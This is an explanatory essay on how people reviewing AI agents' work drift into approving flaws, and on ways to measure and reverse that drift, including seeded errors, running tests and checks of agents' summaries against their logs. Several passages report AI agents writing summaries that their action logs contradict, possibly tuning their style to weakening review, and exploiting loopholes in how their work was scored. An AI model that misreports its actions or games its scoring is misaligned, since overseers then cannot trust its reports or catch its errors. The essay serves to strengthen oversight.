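People may fail to notice even a large change in an AI system. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025), first released in 2023, describes an experiment in which 252 people tried to identify soldiers in American Civil War portraits with the help of facial recognition. Each person did eight searches, each using one of two Microsoft models chosen at random. After every search except the first, participants said whether the model had changed since the previous search.

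Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They said it had changed in 57.0% of their answers when it had, and in 61.6% when it had not. Yet the older model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the newer one only 20.

Participants rated the newer model as more accurate (34 versus 18 on a scale from −100 to 100), so they evidently responded to its quality even though they couldn't tell when it was in use. Nearly every search involved a new portrait, so they may have attributed differences in the results to the photograph. The models date from 2017 and 2021. People who had used one system for months might notice a change more easily than people who had used it for a few minutes.

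Feedback helps people follow unannounced changes in an automated aid's accuracy. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with such an aid. In one experiment, the aid's accuracy dropped from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 decisions and then returned to 90%. The students learned the right answer after each decision and then estimated the chance that the aid would be right next time. Across the three experiments, these estimates moved towards the aid's true accuracy but lagged behind it and did not fully reach it.

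#### Slow declines

An AI system can also get worse gradually. This is called *performance drift* in medical algorithms. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* attributes it mainly to changes in the patients and in how common the predicted outcome is. A purchasing agent's forecasts could similarly get worse as customers' tastes change.

Three related studies tested how people respond to a slow decline in an automated aid's accuracy. Participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange, with advice from the aid. The two colours were almost equally common, so the task was hard. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% for some people and rose from 50% to 100% for others.

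| Study | Feedback on each answer | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | No | Fell when the aid got worse, but also when it improved from 50% |
| Holland and colleagues (2024) | No | No clear change in either group |
| Holland and Neyedli (2025) | Yes | No clear change in either group, but higher among people who started with the accurate aid |

The first study, *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues), also tested an aid that improved from 70% to 100% reliability, and trust in that aid did rise. The third, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), is the most surprising, because participants' trust did not follow the aid's accuracy even though they learned the correct answer every time. In all three studies, participants' accuracy fell along with the aid's, which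 suggests that they kept using it.

The second study, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), measured reliance more directly. It recorded each person's answer before the advice appeared, and then how often people switched when the aid disagreed with them. As the aid became less reliable, switching fell by about three percentage points at each of the five steps, or 15 points in total. That was a small adjustment given that the aid ended up no better than chance, and the downward trend was only borderline statistically significant.

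Even this small adjustment may not mean that people noticed the decline. When the aid is always right, it disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and people tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. As the aid gets worse, it disagrees more often with answers that are right. Suppose someone's first answers are right 70% of the time, and they switch in 60% of disagreements when they are wrong and 40% when they are right. With a perfect aid, they switch in 60% of all disagreements. With an aid that is right half the time, they switch in

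(0.15 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.40) / 0.50 = 46%

of them. Switching has fallen by 14 points although this person treats the aid exactly as before. Reporting switches to right and wrong advice separately would reveal this.

These studies show that people can be slow to respond when an aid gets worse. But the aid's quality changed in every group, so the studies do not show whether people become more willing to accept a flaw that stays the same.

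### An experiment on a recurring flaw

To test that, researchers could keep the agent the same and vary people's experience of its flaw. Suppose they hire buyers to review 60 simulated orders in each of ten sessions, spread over several weeks. The agent follows a script, and six of its recommendations in every session are flawed. The researchers randomly assign buyers to one of three versions:

- **Repeated flaw.** All six flawed orders are for too much slow-moving stock.
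- **Varied flaws.** One of the six is an over-order, and the others have different flaws, such as a duplicate order or the wrong supplier.
- **Late flaw.** The agent makes six other kinds of error per session and no over-orders until session 10.

In session 10, all six flawed orders are over-orders in every version. Half of the buyers in each version learn how their earlier orders turned out. Another group does the same purchasing work without the agent. Each of these features helps test a different explanation.

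| Feature | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The agent's flaw rate and style of writing never change | The agent got worse |
| New reviewers rate the difficulty of the flawed orders in advance, and researchers spread them evenly across sessions | The orders got harder |
| Flawed orders appear at random points within each session | The buyers were tired |
| The repeated-flaw group meets over-orders in session 1 | The buyers trusted the agent from the start |
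| One group meets over-orders only in session 10 | Using any agent for this long makes people less careful |
| Some buyers meet one flaw repeatedly and others meet varied flaws | Frequent errors of any kind have the same effect |
| Half of the buyers get feedback | Buyers accept the flaw because they never see its results |
| Most orders are sound | The buyers simply became readier to approve, or to reject, everything |
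| Buyers give their own figure before seeing the advice on some orders | The buyers could not have done better alone |
| A later session takes place without the agent | The buyers' own standard changed |

The late-flaw group makes it possible to separate the effect of repeated exposure to the flaw from the effect of using the agent. By session 10, both groups have done the same amount of reviewing and seen the same number of errors. Suppose the repeated-flaw group catches 60% of over-orders in session 1 and 20% in session 10, while the late-flaw group catches 45% in session 10. Of the 40-point fall, 15 points would come from general use of the agent and 25 from repeated exposure to over-orders. If both groups caught 20% in session 10, repeated exposure to over-orders would have made no difference.

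Fatigue should build up within a session and fade between sessions. Researchers can therefore compare the first 20 orders in session 1 with the first 20 in session 10. If buyers catch 60% of the flaws in session 1 and 20% in session 10, fatigue within a session cannot explain the decline. Fatigue with the whole job still could, but it should also affect the late-flaw group.

Writing down a figure first may itself reduce drift, so the researchers should ask only a random half of the buyers to do this and compare the two halves. Frequent tests could also keep people alert. To check for this, the researchers could give a random half of the repeated-flaw group only sound orders in one middle session, and see whether the halves differ in the next session.

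In the final session, after a break of perhaps two weeks, buyers should set quantities without the agent. If buyers who repeatedly received the flawed recommendations order more slow-moving stock than those who never used the agent, their standard has probably changed. If they order sensible amounts, they were probably deferring to the agent or not checking its recommendations.

#### How many people it would take

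The researchers would need about 70 buyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 35%. This assumes that each buyer reviews six over-orders in session 10 and that answers from the same buyer have a correlation of 0.3. With seven groups, about 490 buyers would need to finish, so about 550 would need to start if 10% drop out. To test whether feedback changes the effect of repetition by 15 percentage points, the researchers would need about twice as many buyers in each of the groups they compare.

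An online study of this size is feasible. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 1,107 people completed the first of five daily sessions of 20 to 35 minutes, and 999 completed all five. One of its tasks measured over-reliance by including impossible suggestions from an AI system. But professional buyers would be harder to recruit than online participants, and more people would probably drop out over ten sessions than over five.

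Dropouts can also distort the result. If careful buyers find the work tedious and leave, the average catch rate will fall even though no individual buyer has become less careful. Researchers should therefore compare each buyer's later results with their own earlier results, and check whether the buyers who left had caught more flaws at the start than those who stayed.

#### Longer studies

Earlier studies have used parts of this design. Jones and colleagues randomised feedback, but over only five conversations in one session. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks. At the start, middle and end, it tested how accurately they judged claims before, during and after AI help. People were more accurate with the AI, but their accuracy without it declined over the four weeks.

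That decline was 7.7 percentage points per step when the unaided test came straight after the AI's help, and 3.5 points when it came before. The paper suggests that short-term dependence or fatigue explains part of the difference. This is a good reason to put a break before the final session, since researchers who test people immediately after the agent's help could mistake a temporary lapse for a lasting change in judgement.

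Most studies do not include such a session. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* points out that researchers usually measure accuracy, reliance and calibration immediately after people use an AI system. It adds that even studies of repeated use tend to measure whether people rely on the AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason well without it.

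Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose following people in their ordinary use of AI, with short surveys during the day and records of how they search, check and act. Such a study could run for months and detect changes that ten artificial sessions would miss. It could also show whether checking declines before people start accepting more errors. But people would choose their own tools and tasks, so they might check less because they had switched to a better agent or moved on to easier work. Randomly giving some of them feedback, or seeded errors of known difficulty, would make the causes easier to identify.

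## Detecting drift in live work

A company that can't recruit 550 buyers for an experiment can still look for drift among its own buyers. It can record how they review orders, include some with known flaws, and have someone recheck the ones they approved. The agent, the orders and the staff all change during the work, so every warning sign has at least one possible explanation other than drift. These methods therefore reveal less about causes than random assignment would.

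| Method | What the company records | Pattern that suggests drift | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Whether reviewers catch each planted flaw | The catch rate falls | The later flaws were harder or arrived at busier times |
| Review time | How long each item stays open, and how complex it is | Time falls while approvals hold steady, or no longer rises with complexity | Reviewers have become more skilled, or the screen is clearer |
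| Disagreement | Rejections and changes, with reasons | Both become rarer | The agent has improved |
| Requests for evidence | How often reviewers open records or ask for sources | Requests no longer rise with the stakes | The main screen now shows the evidence |
| Blind re-review | A second reviewer's verdict on past approvals | The second reviewer rejects a growing share | The agent got worse, or the second reviewer has hindsight |
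| Summaries against logs | Claims in the agent's summaries that its action logs contradict | Reviewers approve more summaries that contain such claims | The logs are incomplete |

Mitchell and colleagues propose one new method, tracking requests for evidence, and cite earlier work for the other five. Some of that work concerned airports and hospital software, not AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues recommend re-examining past decisions but do not specify that the second reviewer should be blind to the first verdict.

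### Fake threats in real luggage

Seeded errors have been studied most thoroughly in airport security. In threat image projection, software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was fake. If it was, the software removes it and the screener checks the bag again; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The system records whether the screener caught each fake.

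Besides measuring performance, this should counter the prevalence effect, since screeners who regularly see threats have more reason to expect one.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had nearly 50% better odds of catching a real item, so the scores are related to real performance. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone would find 90% of real threats.

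Scores on the fakes also rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have recognised images they had seen before, and the data cannot show which. A company that kept reusing the same 20 seeded orders could likewise see its catch rate rise while its buyers got worse at spotting new flaws.

#### Scores for individuals

One person's score depends heavily on luck. Psychologists measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. At the airport, about 100 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what a longer or shorter test would give:

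new reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the reliability of the original test, and k is the length of the new test divided by that of the original. A buyer who meets one seeded error a week sees 26 in six months, so k is 0.26. If buyers differed from one another as much as the screeners did, the reliability of their scores would be

0.26 × 0.7 / (1 − 0.74 × 0.7) ≈ 0.38

and chance would account for more than 60% of the variation.

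Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.9 would have taken between 357 and 728 fakes per screener in six months, but the average screener saw 345. European rules nevertheless require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise people for their scores. A company with 26 results per buyer has much weaker grounds for using scores in these ways.

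### Making seeded errors realistic and safe

In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) suggests a similar test, which it calls "mystery shopping", for people who review AI decisions. An organisation gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The test works only if reviewers cannot tell that they are being tested.

Airports have not fully managed this. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the images. About a third looked artificial or unrealistic, for instance because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. A screener who learns to look for such oddities could score well and still miss a real bomb.

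The effect on scores was small. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a later experiment with 83 screeners, in which threats lying at an odd angle to the other items were about 6.5 percentage points easier to catch. One image in six had a threat at an odd angle. The paper estimates that without these odd angles, the airport's screeners would have missed 12.8% of fakes instead of 11.7%.

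Errors planted in written work can be obvious in other ways. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems looked for 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The first set of errors was so basic that the systems caught them immediately. Making errors that were harder to catch required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. A tester could do the same with a purchase order by omitting the current stock figure instead of stating a wrong one.

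A company can seed the agent's past mistakes, with new dates and products, instead of inventing flaws. People who have never worked with the agent should confirm that each one is a flaw, since the buyers' standards may have changed. The seeded errors also have to resemble the flaw that worries the company, because a buyer who catches every duplicate invoice may still approve orders for too many garden chairs.

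The company can check whether buyers recognise the tests by comparing how often they catch seeded errors with how often they catch the agent's real flaws. It can estimate the second rate by re-reviewing past orders. If buyers catch 60% of the seeded errors but only 10% of equally difficult real ones, they have probably learned to spot the tests.

Colleagues can also warn the people being tested. Nextgov's *Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test* (2009) describes a 2006 email in which an official at the American airport security agency told staff about a covert test and what the testers looked like. At San Francisco's airport, a private security company followed testers on surveillance cameras and warned screeners before the testers arrived, according to AviationPros' *Airport Screeners Alerted to Inspectors*. A purchasing manager whose own results depend on the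 catch rate should therefore not know which orders are tests.

A screener who misses a fake bomb puts nobody at risk, because the bomb exists only on the screen, but a seeded order that a buyer approves will reach the supplier unless the software stops it. Suppose 20 buyers each review one seeded error a week and catch 60% of them. They will wrongly approve about 416 a year, so if the software fails to stop 1% of these, the company will place about four bad test orders with suppliers. The company should also keep seeded orders out of its stock records, its demand forecasts and any data it uses to train the agent. Tests that are too dangerous for live systems, such as a command that deletes files, belong in a test environment like the one Anthropic used for its planted commands.

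### How many seeded errors it takes

Suppose the buyers' catch rate has fallen from 60% to 30%, and the company compares two periods with the same number of seeded errors in each. It uses a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, it needs

n = [1.645 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 33

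seeded errors in each period. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the 5% and the 80%, and 0.45 is the average of the two catch rates.

If one item in 100 is a seeded error and a buyer reviews 100 items a week, each period lasts 33 weeks. The company would need well over a year to confirm that the buyer's catch rate had halved. Detecting a smaller fall, from 60% to 50%, would require about 305 seeded errors per period, so each period would last nearly six years.

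Pooling results is faster, since ten buyers together see 33 seeded errors in a little over three weeks. But a pooled rate can hide one person's decline. If nine buyers stay at 60% and one falls to 10%, the average drops only to 55%. New staff can also change the pooled rate without anyone changing how they review.

The company could instead plant five errors per 100 items, which would shorten each period to about seven weeks. However, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every extra request for review uses up some of a person's attention and makes routine approval more likely. More frequent errors might also make buyers more alert, so their catch rate may be higher during the test than it would be otherwise. If an agent is wrong only 0.5% of the time, even one planted error per 100 items roughly triples the number of flaws that buyers encounter.

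In either case, the company should draw the seeded errors for both periods at random from the same pool and spread them across the working day. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, cites a study in which screeners' detection of fake threats fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. If most of the later seeded errors came during busy hours, a company could mistake tiredness for drift.

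### A running test

The company can check for a drop in the catch rate without waiting for a full second period by using a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It updates a score after every seeded error and raises an alarm as soon as the score gets too high. In a simple version, the score starts at zero, rises by one for each miss and falls by one for each catch, but never goes below zero. At a catch rate of 60%, the score tends to fall back toward zero, while at 30% it climbs by an average of 0.4 per seeded error.

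The alarm threshold determines how fast the test responds and how often it is wrong. The table gives averages for a score that starts at zero, assuming one seeded error per buyer per week.

| Alarm threshold | Seeded errors before an alarm, catch rate 30% | Seeded errors before a false alarm, catch rate steady at 60% | False alarms a year among 20 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 41 | 25 |
| 6 | 13 | 126 | 8 |
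| 8 | 18 | 329 | 3 |
| 10 | 23 | 800 | 1 |

With a threshold of 6, the company would notice one buyer's decline after about 13 weeks instead of 33. But if it scored 20 buyers separately, it would also wrongly suspect one of them about every six weeks. A threshold of 10 is a fairer comparison with the fixed test because the two have similar false alarm rates. Repeating a 5% test every 33 seeded errors produces a false alarm about once every 660 errors, while a threshold of 10 produces one every 800 and still detects the decline sooner.

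These figures depend on knowing the buyers' normal catch rate. If it had always been 50%, a threshold of 6 would raise a false alarm every 42 seeded errors instead of every 126. A decline from 60% to 50% would also take an average of 42 seeded errors to set off the alarm, so small or gradual declines remain hard to detect.

An alarm shows only that there have been more misses than expected. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI systems in settings such as hospitals, recommends that senior staff judge whether such signals reflect random variation or real drift. In the purchasing team, that would mean checking the workload, the difficulty of the recent tests and any updates to the agent before concluding that a buyer had become careless.

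Somebody also has to look at the results. In 2016 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that some American airports had not reported their screeners' test data over a six-year period. Officials also did not systematically analyse the results for national trends.

### Signs in reviewers' behaviour

Seeded errors test reviewers on a few items a week, while software can record how reviewers handle every item. These records are easy to collect, but they don't directly show whether anyone caught a flaw.

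#### Review time

Average review time is hard to interpret, because practice makes people faster. How much review time rises with complexity is more informative. Suppose that in week 1, buyers spend 20 seconds reviewing a one-line order and 110 seconds reviewing a ten-line order, or 10 seconds for each extra line. By week 20 they spend 15 and 20 seconds, or about half a second for each extra line. An expert might need only four seconds to judge a line, but hardly anyone could do it in half a second.

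Shorter review times could still have an innocent cause, such as a new screen that highlights the only line that differs from last month's order. A steady catch rate for seeded errors would support that explanation. Long review times aren't conclusive either, since a buyer may have opened an order and gone to lunch. If the company sets a minimum review time, buyers can meet it by leaving orders open while they do other work.

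#### Disagreement

When people reject or change fewer recommendations, the cause can be either drift or a better agent, as with a rise in total acceptance. The study that Mitchell and colleagues cite for this sign examined repeated alerts in a clinical computer system. Alert fatigue typically leads people to dismiss warnings, so they disagree with the computer more. When an agent asks for approval, fatigue would probably make people disagree less, so the study supports the method only by analogy.

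The company can learn more by tracking different kinds of disagreement separately. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes recording whether a reviewer refined the agent's decision or replaced it, along with the reason and the model version. Suppose buyers change ten of the agent's orders every week. In week 1, six of these changes reduce the quantity, but in week 20 only one does and the rest correct delivery notes. The total is the same, but the buyers have almost stopped questioning how much the agent orders.

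To rule out that the agent has improved, the company needs a measure of the agent's quality that does not depend on the buyers. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the American retailer Target uses for its product recommendations. A language model scores a sample of the recommendations from 1 to 10 and flags those with low scores for people to examine. In more than six months, the measure revealed two confirmed faults in Target's systems.

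On a set of recommendations that experts had labelled, the version of the judging model in use flagged only 58% of the bad ones, and only 53% of its flags were correct. Its scores can still reveal a trend if its accuracy stays the same, but an update to the model could look like a change in the recommendations. Nesen and colleagues therefore track the scores for both sudden and gradual changes, either of which could come from the model or the recommendations.

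Frequent disagreement doesn't prove that review is good. If a manager told the purchasing staff to reject 10% of orders, they could comply by rejecting orders at random. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with a close look at individual cases.

#### Requests for evidence

Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise, because a reviewer who stops asking questions is probably no longer checking the recommendations. In week 1, a buyer might open the warehouse report for 80% of orders above 10,000 and 20% of those below 1,000. By week 20, the buyer might open it for 10% of both. It is more worrying if the gap between large and small orders disappears than if checking declines overall, which could mean only that the buyer has learned which routine orders need no further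 check.

The company should count how often buyers check the warehouse report separately from how often they ask the agent to justify itself. The consultants who questioned GPT-4 received more arguments for its original answer, so buyers who often question the agent may learn less than those who check the report. The company should also expect the count of report checks to become less meaningful if it becomes a target, because anyone can open a report without reading it.

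Their other new proposal is to compare the agent's style with signs of fatigue in the reviewer. If the agent's summaries become more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire, the agent may be adapting to weak review. Simpler orders could also produce both shorter summaries and faster reviews if they tend to arrive late in the day, so the company would have to compare orders of similar complexity.

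#### Watching the staff

Recording every click is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a company could later use the records to judge employees' performance. That would be unfair, since the same pattern of clicks can come from skill or carelessness. It would also make the data less reliable, because buyers who feared for their jobs would have good reason to click as expected.

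The company can reduce both problems by reporting results for teams, deleting individual records after a fixed time and withholding them from the people who decide pay. It can also tell staff that it uses seeded errors without revealing which ones, much as the airport's screeners knew that fake threats were used to measure their performance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that monitoring can change the behaviour it measures. If buyers review more carefully because any order might be a test, the benefit lasts only as long as the tests continue.

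### Checking past approvals

In a blind re-review, a second person who has never worked with the agent judges a random sample of past orders without knowing what the agent recommended or what the first reviewer decided. The sample should include rejected orders, or the second person will know that someone approved everything in it. This method covers the agent's real flaws, including kinds nobody thought to plant.

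Having a second reviewer check approved orders also requires many more cases than seeding errors. The flawed share of orders that the purchasing staff approve rises from 4.5% in week 1 to 9.3% in week 20. Detecting this rise with the same test as before would take about 345 approved orders in each period, even if the second reviewer recognised every flaw. A tenth as many seeded errors are enough to detect a halved catch rate, because each one is a flaw, while most approved orders are sound.

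The second reviewer should see only what the first one could have seen. Someone who knows that it rained all summer will find an order for 400 garden chairs more foolish than it looked in March. The share of approved orders that are flawed can also rise because the agent got worse, so the company has to include rejected orders when it calculates the catch rate, which is the share of flawed orders that reviewers reject.

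#### What the agent did

A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary may approve a flawed order because the summary is wrong. The company can compare the summary with the agent's action log, which automatically records the files it opened and the commands it ran. If the agent writes that it checked current stock but the log contains no such query, a simple program can flag the mismatch. A rise in flawed orders approved despite accurate summaries would suggest that the problem lies with the reviewers, while a rise in false summaries would suggest that the flaws had become harder to see.

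Agents' own notes can also reveal problems. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a report on AI agents that carry out research, describes four incidents in which agents exploited loopholes in how their work was scored. In two of them, the agents had described the exploit in their reports before the operator noticed it in the scores. Reading the agents' reports was an easy check, but it would have missed the other two exploits.

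Some claims are too complex for a simple program to check, so a company might ask another AI system to compare them with the logs. That system may have the same blind spots as the agent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, cites research which found that different models' errors overlapped more as the models became more capable, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

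A company therefore needs to test its checker with seeded errors too. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers corrupted some of the claims in AI agents' scientific work and measured whether an AI auditor could identify them from the agents' records. They caution that the false claims may have been harder to find for some agents than for others. A company that tested its checker this way would have to keep the difficulty of the errors constant, as it does when it tests its buyers.

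## Reversing drift

By week 20, the purchasing staff catch 10% of the agent's flawed orders, down from 60% in week 1. A remedy reverses this drift if the same people start catching more flawed orders again without simply rejecting more orders of every kind. To show that the remedy caused the improvement, researchers would need a comparison group that had drifted just as far and kept working without the remedy.

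Hardly any experiment comes close to testing how to reverse drift. Researchers usually recruit people who have never used the AI system, apply the remedy within the first hour and measure over-reliance in the same session. This shows whether a remedy stops new users from forming a habit, but a buyer who has approved orders unread for months may respond differently. The right remedy also depends on the cause. A buyer who no longer reads the orders needs a reason to read them, but one who has come to accept larger orders can read every line and still approve too much stock.

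### Restoring information

The company could start telling buyers about unsold stock, since buyers who never hear about it have little reason to doubt the agent. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants learned to resist a consistently wrong adviser only when they saw the right answers. But those participants had just met the adviser, whereas a buyer in week 20 remembers a long run of apparent successes.

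In the earlier example of Bayesian updating, 199 silent approvals and one known failure left a buyer believing that 1.4% of orders were flawed. That belief carries the weight of 210 observations, 3 of them failures. Suppose the company begins to report the true result of every new order, and 10% are flawed. After k reports, the believed flaw rate should be

(3 + 0.1k) / (210 + k)

which is still only 4.2% after 100 reports. With the costs used earlier, a check is worthwhile only above a believed rate of 3.3%, so the buyer would need about 60 reports before checking seemed worth the effort again.

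If the company instead re-examined the 200 old orders and told the buyer that 20 of them had been flawed, the believed rate would rise at once to 22/210, or 10.5%. By this calculation, correcting the old record works much faster than adding new results to it, but someone qualified would have to spend time judging 200 orders. None of the feedback experiments tested this approach on people who had already drifted.

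#### Stating the error rate

An easier option is to tell people how often the AI is wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute tested this with 175 students who classified fictional tissue samples. They told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. The AI mislabelled one kind of sample every time, which made its true error rate 16.7%.

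Students who received no figure made more errors on those samples in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first. The other two groups did not, so the information may have prevented a small drift. But in the second half, only the students who had read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than those with no figure, and this group did not differ significantly from those who had read "80% correct". That gives little support to the paper's advice to emphasise errors over accuracy. Once the students worked without the AI, the three groups no longer differed significantly, either on these samples or on new ambiguous ones.

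In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about errors and bias did reduce the mistakes people carried over from the AI. It made no significant difference whether the AI had missed a disease or reported one that wasn't there.

Ignorance of the error rate does not explain why people followed the AI. The students who received no figure made the most errors, even though they later estimated the rate at 22%, closer to the truth than either of the other groups. An overall rate also does not help a buyer decide which orders to doubt. A notice that the agent orders too much garden furniture might be more useful, although this experiment did not test such a notice. The students read their messages before they started, so at best the messages prevented over-reliance rather than reversed it.

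#### Practice with failures

Seeing a system fail may teach people more than hearing that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a process-control simulation with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. All of them knew that the aid could be wrong, but only some saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. Those people later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though they still did not check everything they needed to. They were new to the system, and the researchers had not let them become complacent before they saw the aid fail.

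A more elaborate exercise failed in *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), where 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right about 80% of them. Between two batches of ten reviews, 177 of the participants did a "debugging" exercise with eight more, half of which the AI got wrong. They had to decide whether its advice was right and fix its choice of words to highlight as evidence, and then learned what they had missed. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

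After the exercise, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. People switched to correct advice less often (RAIR fell from 0.38 to 0.30) and were no better at resisting wrong advice (RSR went from 0.64 to 0.61). The changes in reliance did not differ significantly between people who did the exercise and people who did not, so something else may have caused the fall, but there is no sign that the exercise helped.

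He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early put people off it. These participants also had the opposite problem to the purchasing staff. On average, they thought the AI was right on six reviews in ten, when it was right on eight. An exercise in which it failed half the time was unlikely to correct that underestimate.

Buyers who have drifted into accepting the agent's recommendations could benefit from being more distrustful, provided that they can tell which orders deserve it. An operator in a process-control simulation can look up readings that expose a wrong diagnosis, but someone reading a fake hotel review has no such definite evidence to check. A purchase order is more like the simulation, because the warehouse report shows how much stock the company already has. Training for buyers should therefore use the agent's real mistakes, at roughly their real frequency,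 and show where the evidence against each one was.

### Restoring effort

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people who were replacing ingredients in meals to cut carbohydrates. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's advice, another showed the advice only on request, and the third made them wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary advice and explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

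Dislike of a compulsory step is a minor problem in a single session but becomes serious over months, because buyers who resent the step may complete it without thinking or persuade their manager to remove it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend several such steps for people overseeing agents, but acknowledge that users may prefer systems without them.

Writing down a figure before seeing the agent's is probably the easiest of these steps to add to purchasing. At a minute per order, it would take an hour and 40 minutes for every 100 orders. Requiring it for a random tenth of orders would cut that to ten minutes and still show how well buyers judge demand on their own, but it would protect far fewer orders. The step would also do little for buyers whose own standard has moved.

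Other proposals rely more on the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers at high-stakes moments what evidence would change their minds. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues recommend habits for individuals, such as deciding in advance whether to treat the AI as a tool or an adviser, asking it for the strongest counterargument, matching independent checks to the stakes, and waiting before acting on an important answer. Neither paper tests its suggestions. Voluntary habits also seem weak at reversing established drift, because a buyer who approves orders without reading them is the least likely to remember these habits.

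#### Intervening when trust is high

People may tolerate an extra step better if it appears only when they need it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing fictional patients. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

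Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower.

In one version of the experiment, whenever a person's trust was above 8, the AI gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. At these moments, over-reliance was 10–23% lower and final decisions were 8–20% more accurate than among people who never saw such counter-explanations. The benefits were smaller across all the problems on which the person and the AI disagreed. Showing counter-explanations every time helped less, and when the AI was overconfident, it left highly trusting people worse off than showing none.

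On the science questions, a forced ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance. Since the pause added no information, some of the counter-explanations' benefit may have come from the time people spent reading them. Pausing before every order would add only about 17 minutes per 100 orders. But participants in the experiment didn't have months to get used to the pause, and a buyer who did could easily start checking email during it.

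These results come from groups of only 20 or 30 people. The comparison at moments of high trust is also imperfect. An intervention can change who reports high trust, so the groups being compared may have contained different kinds of people.

A company would have trouble using trust to trigger the extra step. The participants reported their trust after every problem, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately infer it from behaviour alone. A buyer who distrusts the agent but approves its orders because forty more are waiting would never trigger the extra step.

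The study also tested the reverse, giving people arguments for the AI's answer when their trust was below 5. This made them less likely to reject correct answers. The same approach could be dangerous in purchasing, because an agent that argued hardest with its most sceptical users might talk them out of the checks they still made.

Because trust rose and fell during the session, some people already trusted the AI highly before the extra step appeared. The experiment therefore comes slightly closer than most to treating an established problem. But that trust had formed only minutes earlier, and everyone received feedback after each problem, which most buyers don't get.

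### Restoring practice

Some of the best evidence that a low catch rate can recover comes from a flight simulator study. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people steer and manage fuel while an automated routine monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, participants noticed few of the automation's failures. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes before the automation took over again. Afterwards, they caught significantly more of its failures.

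This remedy worked on people who were already monitoring badly, which is what a company needs once its buyers have drifted. But detection was poor from the beginning, so the manual period may have improved detection that was always low instead of reversing a decline. The manual period also came after 40 minutes of use instead of 20 weeks, and it helped people notice equipment failures, which is a different task from judging whether an order is too large.

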